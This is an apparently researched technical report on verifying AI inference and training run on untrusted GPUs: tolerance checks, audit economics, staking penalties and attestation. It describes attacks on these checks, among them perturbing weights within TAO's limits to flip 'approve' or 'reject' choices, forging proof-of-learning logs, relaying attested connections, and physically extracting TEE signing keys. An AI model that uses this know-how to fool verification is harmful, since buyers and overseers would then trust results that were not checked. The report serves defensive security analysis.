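In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) built an optimistic scheme that tolerates rounding differences between machines instead of requiring exact agreement. They ran each model on four types of GPU, measured how much the results of each operation differed, and set the operation's limit at three times the largest difference. If a challenger finds a result outside the limits, a search finds the first operation that exceeded its limit.

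The scheme then compares the provider's output with a mathematical estimate of the most rounding error the operation could produce. If the output falls outside that bound, the provider loses the dispute automatically. If it falls inside the bound but outside the measured limit, which is 100 to 1,000 times tighter, a committee reruns the operation and votes. The committee needs an honest majority, so the scheme is again vulnerable to Sybil attacks, although each member recomputes only one operation.

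TAO slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3% and raised no false disputes in 1,000 honest runs. Yao and colleagues also attacked it by slightly changing the numbers inside each model to alter its output while staying within the limits. None of the 1,250 attempts per model succeeded. When TAO used the mathematical bound alone, up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B succeeded.

The zero success rate is less reassuring than it sounds because each attack tried to make the model choose a randomly selected token. For Qwen3-8B, those tokens typically started about 20 points behind the leading one in the model's scores, and the attacks closed the gap by about two points at the limits TAO uses. A two-point gain makes a token roughly seven times as likely relative to its rival. That is far too little for a typical random token, but it may be enough when the model is choosing between two plausible ones, such as "approve"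 and "reject". An attacker who waits for such a case could succeed much more often than these tests suggest.

### Proof-of-learning and how it broke

Tolerance has a worse history in training. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Hengrui Jia and colleagues, proposed that a provider keep a log of its intermediate weights, the data it used between them and its settings. A verifier replays some stretches of the log, usually those where the weights changed most. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the test for each step as

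d(θ′, g(θ, x)) ≤ ε,

where θ and θ′ are two successive sets of weights in the log, g(θ, x) is what the verifier gets by training θ on the data x, and d measures the distance between the results. The tolerance ε allows for honest differences between GPUs. The designers believed that forging a log would cost at least as much as training the model.

Five months later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, forged valid logs with much less computation. Their forger starts with the finished model, invents a series of earlier ones, and alters training examples until one training step on them leads from each invented model to the next, within the tolerance. The method resembles altering an image slightly so that a model misclassifies it.

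All seven original authors joined Fang in writing *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports their conclusion that the weaknesses were systemic and that fixing them would require a better understanding of how training works. It still lists a robust version of proof-of-learning as an open problem. Setting ε to zero would not have fixed the original scheme, because honest providers with a different GPU would then fail verification.

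Verde and the rounding logs keep the practice of saving checkpoints and replaying part of the run, but they compare results exactly. They also leave a forger less freedom, because the buyer fixes the starting weights, the data and its order before training begins, so altered examples would not match. Exact comparison also takes less storage. To check every step of GPT-2 training, proof-of-learning would store 2.78 GB of weights per step, about 140 times as much as the rounding log. Arun and colleagues think approximate checks like proof-of-learning may still be good enough for low-value jobs.

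### What Gensyn offers in late 2026

Gensyn's main network opened on 22 April 2026, according to Binance's *Gensyn's Vision*. Its first application was Delphi, a market where people trade on the answers to questions and an AI model settles the outcome.

Gensyn's Reproducible Execution Environment (REE), which runs inference with an updated version of RepOps, is the more useful product for a buyer of computation. The current version, 0.8.0, supports models of up to 72 billion parameters. Gensyn describes the reproducible mode as "slightly slower" than the others. Each run produces a receipt with hashes of the model version, the prompt, the settings and the output.

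REE can check a receipt in two ways. The "validate" command only recomputes the hashes from the receipt's contents, so a made-up answer can pass. The "verify" command runs the whole job again and compares the output. *Introducing REE* calls this "independent re-execution". It is replication with the rounding problem removed. Verifying takes about as much work as the original job, and the buyer needs a machine that can run the model.

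Buyers should also keep the version of REE that produced a receipt, because newer versions may not reproduce older results. Gensyn publishes some of the code, but other parts are proprietary, so an outsider can't inspect everything that a verification depends on.

Training is further behind. Gensyn built an evaluation tool called Judge on top of Verde for its earlier test network. It has since archived that network's training products, including RL Swarm, in which strangers' machines trained models together. According to its documentation, no official swarms are running. Its roadmap for the third quarter of 2026 listed auditable training as still to be built. As of late November 2026, Gensyn does not appear to offer a live service that trains models on strangers' machines and uses Verde to settle disputes.

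## Setting audit rates and penalties

Recomputing every job roughly doubles the cost, so a cheap market can check only a sample. Sampling can still deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. Hyperbolic, a company that runs AI models on other people's GPUs, compares this to ticket inspection on trains. With a $10 ticket, a $100 fine and inspectors checking one passenger in ten, someone who never buys a ticket pays an average of $10 a ride in fines, the same as the ticket price.

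In general, cheating does not pay if

p × d × K ≥ g

where

- p is the audit rate, the share of jobs that an auditor checks
- d is the detection rate, the probability that an audit exposes a provider who cheated on that job
- K is the collateral, the money a provider loses if caught
- g is the gain from cheating on one job, such as the electricity saved by running a smaller model.

The left side is the average loss from cheating once. If the inspectors missed half the people without tickets, d would be 0.5 and they would have to check one passenger in five.

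### Unpaid earnings as collateral

In a permissionless market, an anonymous owner of one gaming PC may have no money to lock up as collateral. Lin and Zhang propose holding back each payment for a week, so a provider caught cheating loses everything it has earned but not yet received.

Suppose a provider completes λ jobs a day at a price of r each, and the market holds payments for W days. After the first W days, the provider always has K = rλW at stake. Lin and Zhang cautiously assume that cheating saves the whole price of the job, so g = r, which is the most it can save if honest work is profitable. The condition becomes p ≥ 1/(dλW), and the number of audits per day, pλ, must be at least 1/(dW). With 90% detection and a seven-day window, the minimum is 0.16 audits a day. Lin and Zhang double it for safety, to 0.32, or about one audit every three days.

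The number of jobs cancels out of the calculation because a busier provider has more to lose. At 0.32 audits a day, a provider that cheats on every job is caught after 3.5 days on average. It saves at most 3.5 days' income and then loses seven days' income, whether it serves 200 customers a day or 20,000.

| Jobs a day | Payments at stake | Minimum audit rate | With safety factor of 2 | Audits in a newcomer's first week |
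|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,400 | 1 in 1,260 | 1 in 630 | 16 |
| 2,000 | 14,000 | 1 in 12,600 | 1 in 6,300 | 21 |
| 20,000 | 140,000 | 1 in 126,000 | 1 in 63,000 | 26 |

An established provider needs only about two audits a week. Newcomers need more because they have little to lose. At its *j*th job, a newcomer has *j* payments at stake, so the audit rate (with the safety factor) is 2.2/*j*. An auditor always checks the first two jobs, and checks the tenth with 22% probability and the hundredth with 2.2%. Since an audit misses a cheat 10% of the time, the newcomer also needs a deposit of about a ninth of one payment for its first job.

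This also deals with providers who discard their identities, because a provider who returns under a new name starts again with nothing at stake and heavy auditing. But the market pays for those audits, and a new identity's first ten jobs take about five of them, so a market full of short-lived providers would recheck half its work.

The table assumes that all jobs pay about the same. A provider could build up collateral on small jobs and then cheat on one large one, so the audit rate has to rise with the price of the job.

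### False accusations

Audits also hurt honest providers, because an auditor sometimes mistakes a rounding difference for a cheat. Let f be the false-flag rate, the probability that an audit of an honest job ends in an accusation. Each job then costs an honest provider an average of p × f × K. Suppose honest providers will tolerate losing at most 1% of their income this way:

p × f × K ≤ 0.01r

To deter cheating, the expected penalty must be at least r, the amount a provider gains by cheating. This means p × d × K ≥ r, where p is the audit rate, d is the detection rate and K is the penalty. Audits also wrongly flag some honest providers, who lose p × f × K on average, where f is the false-flag rate. Keeping that loss to at most 1% of r while still deterring cheating requires f/d ≤ 1%, so with 90% detection the false-flag rate must be at most 0.9%.

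Raising the penalty K doesn't make up for a less accurate judge, because doubling K halves the number of audits needed for deterrence but doubles the loss from each false accusation. At the minimum audit rate and f = 0.9%, an honest provider is falsely accused about once every 700 days and loses seven days' income each time, which puts its loss right at the limit of 1% of income. With f = 0.1%, a provider serving 2,000 jobs a day can be audited at up to nine times the minimum rate without exceeding that limit. With f = 1%, no audit rate both deters cheating and keeps an honest provider's loss within 1%.

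The 0.9% limit on f doesn't include the safety factor, which doubles the audits and therefore the false accusations. A market that uses the factor needs f below 0.45%.

Some of the earlier tests would not meet this standard. For example, Model Equality Testing's error rates in its controlled trial give an f/d of 5.7%. TOPLOC's results would meet the standard, at least for the substitutions its designers tried.

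The limit on the judge's false-flag rate is looser if cheating saves less than the full payment. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) estimates from market prices that using a cheaper model saves 15–40% of the payment. If the saving is 25%, the false-flag rate can be up to 3.6%. Lin and Zhang also suggest letting the judge abstain in doubtful cases and letting providers appeal. A second automatic test is less useful than it sounds, because a hardware difference that causes a false flag in the first test will often cause one in the second.

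All of this comes from a model, and there is little evidence from live markets. BeeNet's operator says that it holds earnings for seven days and audits by rerunning jobs, but Lin and Zhang could not verify how the system works internally. Their test requests do not show how often BeeNet catches cheats or accuses honest owners. BeeNet also pays in internal credits, so the threat of losing earnings is weak for an owner who has no use for the credits.

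### Proof of sampling

Hyperbolic's system, proof of sampling, uses a deposit, or stake, as collateral. Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, describe the original version. The network gives a job to a random provider and, with probability p, gives the same job to a second one. If the results match, both get paid. If they differ, an arbitration process decides who was dishonest and takes that provider's stake. Honesty is the best strategy for everyone if

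p > C / ((1 − q)(R + S)),

where C is the cost of doing the job, R the payment, S the stake and q the share of the network's providers that the cheat controls. This is the basic condition again. The gain is C, the cheat risks R + S, and the audit fails only if the second provider is an accomplice, so d = 1 − q.

If a job costs half a cent to run and pays one cent, and a cheat controls 10% of the network, the minimum audit rate is 0.55% with a $1 stake and 56% without one.

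The formula has no false-flag rate because Zhang and Wang assume that honest results always match. They planned to ensure this with special arithmetic, which can slow a GPU considerably. In Hyperbolic's later description, trusted validators repeat the jobs. They audit newer providers more often, and the audit rate depends on the provider's stake and reputation. Using trusted validators makes collusion less likely, but buyers have to trust whoever picks them.

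Gonka's *Glossary* describes a similar rule on another live network, which checks 1–10% of jobs, with fewer checks for hosts that have a good reputation. Even 1% is about 60 times the rate Lin and Zhang calculate for a provider with 2,000 jobs a day.

A stake puts money at risk from the first job, but excludes GPU owners who can't afford one. Reputation requires no deposit, but it doesn't deter a provider who is about to leave. Such a provider can behave well until audits become rare, then cheat until caught. Withholding earnings avoids this problem because audits become rarer only as the money at risk grows.

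A departing provider must not be able to withdraw its stake before the audits are finished. According to Gonka's *Collateral*, deposits remain at risk during withdrawal for one epoch by default (about 23 hours), so an audit that takes two days would finish too late.

Many staking networks take only part of the stake for each offence. Shang and colleagues point out that the penalty shrinks with each offence while the gain from cheating stays the same. If each offence costs 20% of the remaining stake, a $100 stake falls to $80 and then to $64, and an audit rate that was just high enough to deter cheating at $100 becomes too low. They calculate that providers on three existing systems, including VeriLLM, could earn 1.5–8% more by cheating.

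The problem is real, but those percentages assume stakes that only just meet the basic condition. Shang and colleagues estimate that a stake is at least 1,000 times the payment for a job. At the lowest audit rate (0.5%) and penalty (10% of the stake) they consider, a provider that cheats on a job would lose an average of at least half the payment and save at most 0.4 of it. Allowing for the shrinking stake raises the 0.4 only to about 0.41, so the three systems should still deter cheating.

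In Shang and colleagues' simulations, taking a provider's whole stake made every cheating strategy lose money. However, an honest provider would lose its entire stake after one false accusation. Gonka instead takes only part of the deposit for invalid answers, at most once per epoch. After the first penalty of the day, further cheating puts no more of the deposit at risk until the next epoch.

### Choosing the jobs and the auditors

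These calculations fail if providers can tell which jobs an auditor will check. In Lin and Zhang's design, the receipt for each job goes into a public log first. The market then publishes a random number and hashes it together with the receipt. If the hash, read as a fraction between 0 and 1, is below p, an auditor checks the job. Anyone can repeat this calculation, so the operator can't secretly spare a friend or single out a rival.

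The operator or the auditor can still lie about the result. A cheat who is about to lose 14,000 payments can offer an auditor far more than the fee for one audit. If the cheat controls 30% of the auditors and the market picks one at random, the detection rate falls from 90% to 63%. The market then needs 43% more audits, and the highest acceptable false-flag rate falls to 0.63%.

Auditors may also have a reason to accuse honest providers. In *EigenAI* (2026), verifiers receive part of a convicted provider's stake, which rewards careful checking but also gives them a financial interest in convicting. Two-thirds of a committee must agree to a conviction, so a single verifier cannot convict a provider alone.

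Laziness among auditors is harder to prevent because of the verifier's dilemma. If penalties work, almost nobody cheats, so an auditor who approves everything without checking is nearly always right. But once auditors stop checking, cheating becomes profitable again.

Rewards for catching cheats don't eliminate cheating. *opML* shows that checking is worthwhile only if providers cheat often enough for the average reward to cover the cost of checking. If a check costs one cent and catching a cheat earns $10, a provider can cheat on just under one job in 1,000 without giving anyone a financial reason to check. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) finds the same problem in checks on training, for any finite reward.

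*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) proposes planting errors for auditors to find. In its system, TrueBit, the provider commits to both a right and a wrong answer, and a random draw determines which one it must present. About once in 1,000 jobs, it is the wrong one. An auditor who spots a planted error wins a jackpot, and the buyer still gets the right answer afterwards. If a check costs one cent, the jackpot has to be at least $10.

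One person could try to collect the jackpot several times under different names. TrueBit therefore pays each of k successful auditors the jackpot divided by 2^(k−1). Two auditors receive one full jackpot in total, and three receive only three-quarters of one.

Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that verification would add 500–5,000% to the price of a job, more than having three providers do it. Their system is expensive partly because it must attract an auditor to every job with prizes that are rarely won. A market that audits one job in thousands could presumably plant errors among those audits for much less. Landis (2023) warns in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* that somebody has to pay the penalties for planted errors, and that if only certain participants plant them, auditors may check only those participants.

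Bittensor, a network in which validators score the providers of AI services, has had a version of this problem. Validators earn more when their scores are close to the consensus. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, many large validators copied the published scores, submitted their weighted median and earned more than any honest validator. Bittensor can now hide scores temporarily, but this works only if the correct scores keep changing.

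The correct verdict in an audit is nearly always "honest", so a lazy auditor can guess it without seeing other auditors' verdicts. This is a problem for VeriLLM because it pays verifiers who agree with the main group (6 units in Wang and colleagues' example) and fines those who disagree (2 units). It is therefore important that VeriLLM also requires verifiers to reveal randomly chosen numbers from their own calculations, because they can't guess these numbers.

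### Saboteurs and faulty machines

The calculations so far leave out a saboteur's gain, because it comes from outside the market. Suppose a Mac owner earns $1.23 a day, the figure reported for Darkbloom, and the market holds seven days' pay. The owner then has less than $9 at stake. If somebody offers the owner $1,000 to slip a vulnerable software package into a buyer's code, the expected penalty is less than $8, even if the market audits every job and each audit has a 90% chance of catching the sabotage.

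Landis derives a minimum audit rate of Z/(Z + K) for cases where discovery comes early enough to cancel the saboteur's outside gain, Z. This assumes that every audit finds the problem. With Z = $1,000 and K = $9, the market would have to audit 99% of jobs.

A provider can sometimes benefit from a wrong answer even if somebody soon corrects it. Teutsch and Reitwießner imagine a computation that controls a payout of 1,000 ether, Ethereum's currency, while the provider's deposit is only 10. The person who stands to lose the payout could take the job, give a wrong answer and forfeit the deposit just to cause a delay.

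Audits are also unlikely to catch a saboteur who strikes once. If one job in 10,000 is bad and the market audits 1% of jobs, the bad job has a 1% chance of being audited. With 90% detection, the chance of catching it is 0.9%. At the table's audit rate of 1 in 6,300, that chance falls to 0.014%. With a 1% audit rate and 90% detection, a provider would have to tamper with 77 jobs before auditors had an even chance of catching at least one, and with 332 before the chance reached 95%.

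Frequent cheating is much easier to find. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) calculate that about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of exposing a provider who cheats on 10% of requests, even if auditing a dishonest request reveals the cheating only 1% of the time. They assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, and they exclude attackers who are willing to use extra computation.

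Penalties can't deter hardware faults either. Suppose a machine gets one job in 100 wrong. At 0.32 audits a day and a 90% detection rate, it would take almost a year on average to detect an error, and an honest owner would then lose a week's pay. Regular hardware tests are a better way to find such machines.

A low audit rate suits large batches of cheap jobs, such as translations, where a few bad results do little harm. If one wrong answer could be disastrous, the buyer has to check every answer before using it, because even 90% detection would let one bad answer in ten through.

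## Using hardware attestation

A trusted execution environment is a part of a chip that isolates a program and its data from everything else on the machine, including software the owner controls. It is meant to stop the owner from reading or altering the work. An audit cannot tell a buyer whether the owner read the prompts, and even a good one misses some wrong answers. The chip's signed attestation lets a buyer check remotely that the environment is running and what software it started with.

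### One protected area on two chips

In a server, the protected area is usually a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The software that manages virtual machines can normally read all of their memory, so whoever controls the server can too. With Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the server owner's software never receives.

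Large language models also need a GPU, which has its own memory. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode, in which the GPU and the virtual machine agree on keys and encrypt the data they send each other. GPUs in the same server can also encrypt the traffic between them. Intel (2026) explains in its guide to GPU attestation that a GPU is not a complete trusted execution environment on its own, because a protected virtual machine has to check the GPU and manage the data it receives. Without a protected virtual machine, the computer's owner could read the prompts before they reached the GPU.

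### From random number to decryption key

Chutes, the network behind the GraVal speed test, runs protected virtual machines on its providers' servers. Before one of them can take work, the network's validator attests it:

1. The validator sends a fresh random number. The processor's signed report has to include it, so the provider can't reuse an old report.
2. The machine collects its measurements, which are hashes of the software it started. As the virtual machine boots, the processor hashes the firmware, the bootloader, the core of the operating system and other critical parts. The GPU measures its own firmware.
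3. The processor signs a report containing the measurements and the random number. A certificate from Intel (or AMD, on its servers) shows that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. The GPU signs a second report, and Nvidia vouches for that key.
4. The validator checks both signatures and compares the measurements with known-good values. Chutes supplies these for its own software, and Nvidia for its firmware and drivers.
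5. If everything matches, a key server releases the key to the virtual machine's encrypted disk. A provider who has modified the software doesn't get the key, so the machine can't finish starting up.

The verified GPU report lists the card's model, its firmware and driver versions, and whether debugging is off. A timed challenge can only provide indirect evidence of such details. Nvidia checks these reports through an online service and also supplies software for checking them locally. Nvidia's *GPU Evidence Verification* advises against running that software on an untrusted host, because the host's owner could tamper with the check.

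Chutes says buyers can fetch the attestation reports and compare the measurements with its public code. But several of its security components are closed source, so buyers can confirm that a machine runs the software Chutes approved but can't inspect all of that software.

### Malicious code and redirected traffic

Chutes itself argues that attestation isn't enough, because a hash identifies a program without showing whether it is malicious. Somebody could deploy a copy of a language-model service with one extra line that sends every prompt to a log. The protected area would shield that program from the machine's owner just as well as a harmless one. Chutes therefore allows only software images that it has signed, and by default blocks their outgoing connections. Buyers then have to trust Chutes instead of the GPU's owner.

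A provider can also pass attestation with a genuine protected machine and then send the customer's connection to a different one, so the signed report is accurate but describes a machine the customer isn't using. Agar describes this attack in *Please excuse our absence from Proof of Talk in Paris*, an update on Chutes' engineering work.

Putting the connection's key in the report prevents this. The virtual machine creates a key pair, keeps the private key in its protected memory, and puts a hash of the public key in a report field whose contents it can choose. When the buyer connects, the machine at the other end must prove that it holds the matching private key. The unprotected machine doesn't have it, so the connection fails. The provider can still relay the encrypted traffic but can't read it. As Agar points out, this works only if the buyer's software refuses any other key.

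SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which tested seven ways of binding attestation to a connection and found that none prevented relay attacks. In a relay attack, a client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. The affected products include the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

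Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, is less pessimistic. Sakurai agrees that designs that bind only a random number to the connection are weak. But if the report covers the server's certificate, an attacker needs either the matching private key or the chip's own signing key. Sakurai assumes that only a physical attack can leak either key, which leaves out ordinary bugs in the protected program. Under that assumption, binding the key solves the redirection problem as long as the hardware protects both keys.

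### Privacy, weights and faults

The main benefit of attestation is privacy, which checking answers can't provide. If the protection holds, the GPU's owner can't read the prompts, answers or weights, so a company could rent strangers' GPUs to run a model it doesn't want to publish. Attestation also covers every job instead of a sample, so it can stop someone who would sabotage only a single job.

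Some information can still leak. According to AMD's *TDXRay*, researchers showed that the host can trace which parts of memory an Intel-protected virtual machine uses. AMD reviewed the techniques for its own chips and classed them as known and out of scope. Agar warns of a simpler leak, in which the virtual machine writes sensitive data to system logs that the host can see.

Attestation doesn't automatically show that a machine is running the right model. In *PAL\*M* (2026), which proposes ways to attest properties of large models, the GPU's report covers properties including its boot code, its firmware and whether it is in confidential mode, none of which depends on the model's weights. At Chutes, the boot measurements cover the system software, and the machine downloads the model afterwards. Chutes calls its random reads of the weight files and its per-token hashes "the primary defense"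 against model substitution, even on protected machines.

Those checks become stronger there because the owner can't alter the program that reads the file or computes the hash. More directly, the measured program could hash the weights as it loads them and include the result in the signed report. At 1 GB per second, hashing a 140 GB model would take 2 minutes 20 seconds each time the program starts.

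A signature also doesn't show that the arithmetic is right. An H100 with a defective circuit would produce a valid report but wrong answers, so the buyer still needs burn-in tests and repeated calculations. Attestation doesn't prevent the owner from switching the machine off either.

### How much slower protected GPUs are

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads with confidential computing on and off, using one server with eight B200s. Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai, a vendor that benefits from low overhead figures, but they also report the high ones. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) tests the older H100.

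| Hardware | Workload | Slowdown | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Inference | 4–8% | Chrapek and Copik |
| One B200 | Inference, tuned software | under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s | Inference, tuned software | about 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | Inference, tuned software | about 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200 | Inference, software as shipped | 35–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
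| Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

The H100 penalty shrank as the batches and prompts grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) found a similar pattern on the H200.

The calculations run at full speed, and the delay comes from communication. The processor sends the GPU a stream of small commands, and Asad and Grunseid found that each takes about 12 microseconds longer when encrypted. In their test, which sends 181 commands for each step of writing text, protection raised the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. (At 12 microseconds per command, these delays would account for only 2.2 of the extra 3.7 milliseconds, so the true delay per command was probably longer.) When they recorded all the commands in advance and sent them as one, the time rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds. A provider with badly configured software could therefore lose a third of its output while a competitor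 on the same hardware loses almost nothing.

Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange data and must encrypt all of it. The tests covered a single server, so they don't show the slowdown that protection would cause in a training run spread across many sites. They also left out the time needed for attestation and for starting a protected machine.

Even 8% is small compared with running every job twice. Agar writes that Chutes has moved all its workloads to protected machines and that its validator therefore no longer needs GPUs. The move also forced Chutes to drop or combine many of the models it offered.

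### Which machines qualify

Intel lists the H100, H200, B100 and B200 as supported by its attestation software. Chutes has also added the B300 and the RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card, according to Agar. Neither list includes a gaming card.

Attestation also depends on the rest of the computer. TDX needs a server processor, and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) notes that Intel also requires at least eight memory modules. A gaming PC with an RTX 4090 meets neither requirement, and its GPU doesn't qualify either. A network that requires this kind of attestation therefore excludes the cheapest supply in the market. Buyers can check those machines only with tests that don't rely on vendor keys, such as timing challenges and latency maps.

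Darkbloom tries to offer privacy on home computers anyway. Its Macs keep their keys in Apple's Secure Enclave, a separate security area of the chip, and use Apple's system for attesting managed devices. But *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, points out that these Macs rely on macOS for isolation and lack the hardware memory encryption that TDX and SEV-SNP provide. An owner who got around macOS's defences could presumably read the prompts.

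### When the owner attacks the hardware

Intel and AMD designed their protection for data centres, where guards and locked doors keep strangers away from the servers. A permissionless provider has unlimited physical access to the server. Since 2025, researchers have shown that attacks using such access cost little. SGX, in the table, is an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

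| Attack | Disclosed | What it broke | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | SGX on older servers | under €50 |
| WireTap | September 2025 | SGX on older servers, including its signing keys | under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP on current servers, including Intel signing keys | under $1,000 |
| DDRop | September 2026 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP on current servers, including TDX attestation | $159 |

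The figure for Battering RAM comes from the KU Leuven researchers who led the work. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that WireTap took less than 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15 minutes. An earlier estimate put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at around $170,000. An eight-GPU server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so $1,000 for attack equipment would be a small extra expense for its owner.

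Chuang and colleagues did the most damage by stealing signing keys from machines that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With those keys, they could sign reports describing any software they liked. They also presented another computer's Nvidia report as their own, and ran GPU jobs with no protection while still passing attestation. A buyer relying on those reports would have been wrong about the software, the GPU and whether the prompts were private.

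The DDRop attack requires one short visit to the server, after which the attacker can do the rest through software. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) read the memory of a protected virtual machine on an Intel server and, separately, made a tampered virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one. A stricter Intel setting blocks the memory read but not the false attestation. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers call DDRop the first attack of its type to alter data on an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading it.

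Some attacks need no equipment. *Mior* (2026) describes one on AMD servers that lets someone who controls the host's software read and change protected memory or forge valid reports. *SKYFALL* describes another that extracts data from AMD-protected virtual machines. Vendors can usually fix flaws like these with updates, which networks can then require, but updates can't fix the flaws that physical attacks exploit.

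Both vendors responded that their security guarantees do not cover physical attacks. After WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) said it did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public notice of a security flaw, because it had stated the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. Intel kept this position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations.

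That answer is reasonable for a customer of a large cloud company, who mainly needs protection from the company's software and its other tenants, but it doesn't help a buyer on a permissionless network. Chuang and colleagues make the same point, and report that Intel considers it impossible to change existing processors' memory encryption with an update. Sakurai thinks waiting for new hardware is unrealistic, partly because Intel has discontinued an older design that resisted these attacks, and performance was one of its reasons.

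Chutes claims that a processor's signed report "cannot be forged" and that not even the server's owner can see the data. Both claims are overstated if the provider is willing to attack its own server. Chutes does expect hardware flaws, and argues that its other layers would limit the damage. Its block on outgoing connections would stop a malicious program from sending prompts out, but it would not stop an owner from reading them directly from memory. The results of its software checks come from inside the same protected machine, so they are unreliable once that protection fails.

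Attestation still makes cheating harder, because a provider who only wants to save electricity may not have the skills or patience to attack a server. The buyer can also keep auditing answers for correctness by rerunning jobs, which doesn't depend on the chip's signature.

Comparing answers from several machines can't protect privacy, and it increases the risk of exposure. Suppose one owner in a hundred would attack the hardware. A buyer who sends a prompt to one machine has a 1% chance of exposing it, and a buyer who sends it to three machines with different owners has about a 3% chance. Comparing the three answers does protect against a wrong result as long as one of the owners is honest, so a buyer with private data has to choose between that protection and a lower risk of exposure.

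### Proving who holds the machine

Intel advises buyers to "understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting". Buyers can't learn this from an ordinary attestation report, because a server in a guarded data centre and one in a garage can produce the same measurements.

Sakurai proposes that the organization running the machines also issue a signed certificate for each one, containing the unique ID of its protected processor. The buyer checks that this ID matches the one that comes with the attestation report. A forger with a key stolen from some other chip fails this check, because the chip maker's certificates tie that key to an ID the organization hasn't certified. The extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel machines. The check proves only that the organization vouches for the chip, so the buyer has to trust the organization's physical security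 and purchasing process.

Intel has a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its processors. Proof of Cloud, run by a group of organizations, instead keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. Its members have to verify each machine, for example by visiting it, and then approve the entry by majority vote.

All of these reintroduce the vetting that permissionless markets were supposed to remove. The developer's post on permissionless systems surveyed the networks that had responded publicly to WireTap and TEE.fail, and found none that said it would keep admitting anyone with only a valid attestation report. Secret Network, a blockchain for private data, now accepts machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud without manual approval, because Microsoft's signature shows where they are. Operators of other machines need a place on a whitelist or a vote by the network, according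 to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

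## Using cryptographic proofs of computation

An attestation report is only as trustworthy as the signing key inside the provider's chip, which a determined owner can extract. A cryptographic proof of computation doesn't require trusting the provider's hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, runs the model, and returns a proof with each answer. Anyone with the commitment, prompt, answer and proof can check that the answer follows from the committed weights and the prompt, without needing a GPU or a copy of the model.

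A dishonest provider has practically no chance of making a valid proof for a wrong answer. Checking the proof works equally well whether the provider ran a cheaper model, tampered with the reply or had a faulty memory chip. It also works on a single job, unlike an audit that samples one job in thousands.

Many of these proofs are also zero-knowledge, which means that they show the buyer that the answer is correct without revealing anything else about the weights. This is useful to a company that sells answers from a secret model. It is less useful in a permissionless market, because the untrusted GPU provider needs the weights to run the model and can also read the prompt.

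The buyer also has to know that the commitment is to the advertised model. A provider could commit to a small model, label it as a larger one, and still produce a valid proof for every answer. The commitment therefore has to come from the model's developer or someone else the buyer trusts.

### The sum-check protocol

Matrix multiplication is the main operation in a language model. The usual way to prove that one was done correctly is the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced in 1990. Suppose matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The provider claims that the product C = AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

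1. The checker picks random weights to blend each matrix into fewer numbers, say −2 and 3 for the rows and −1 and 2 for the columns. Blending the rows of A gives (7, 8), blending the columns of B gives (7, 9), and blending C both ways gives 121. If C is right, 7 × 7 + 8 × 9 must equal 121.
2. The provider draws a straight line through each pair of numbers. The line 7 + x equals 7 at x = 0 and 8 at x = 1, and the line 7 + 2x equals 7 and 9. The provider multiplies the lines and sends the result, 49 + 21x + 2x².
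3. The checker adds the values of this polynomial at 0 and 1, and gets 49 + 72 = 121, as claimed.
4. The checker picks a random x, say 5. The polynomial gives 204. The lines give 12 and 17, whose product is also 204, so the checker accepts.

Suppose the provider had claimed 51 instead of 50 in the last entry of C. The blended total would be 127, so the provider would have to send a different polynomial to pass step 3. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than two points. If the checker picks x at random from a trillion possible values, the false polynomial has at most a two-in-a-trillion chance of passing step 4. The blending in step 1 could also hide an error, but the probability is similarly tiny.

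The protocol has no advantage for a sum of two terms. But with 4,096 terms, it takes only 12 rounds, because each round halves the number of terms and 2^12 is 4,096. The provider sends three numbers per round, or 36 in total.

The checker still needs the values of the two lines in step 4, and it doesn't have the weights. The provider supplies the value for the weight matrix, with a short proof that it agrees with the commitment. The value for the other matrix depends on activations from the previous layer, so it becomes a new claim about that layer, which another sum-check tests. This continues back to the prompt, which the checker knows. (Freivalds' check uses the same random blending, but the checker needs the full matrices.)

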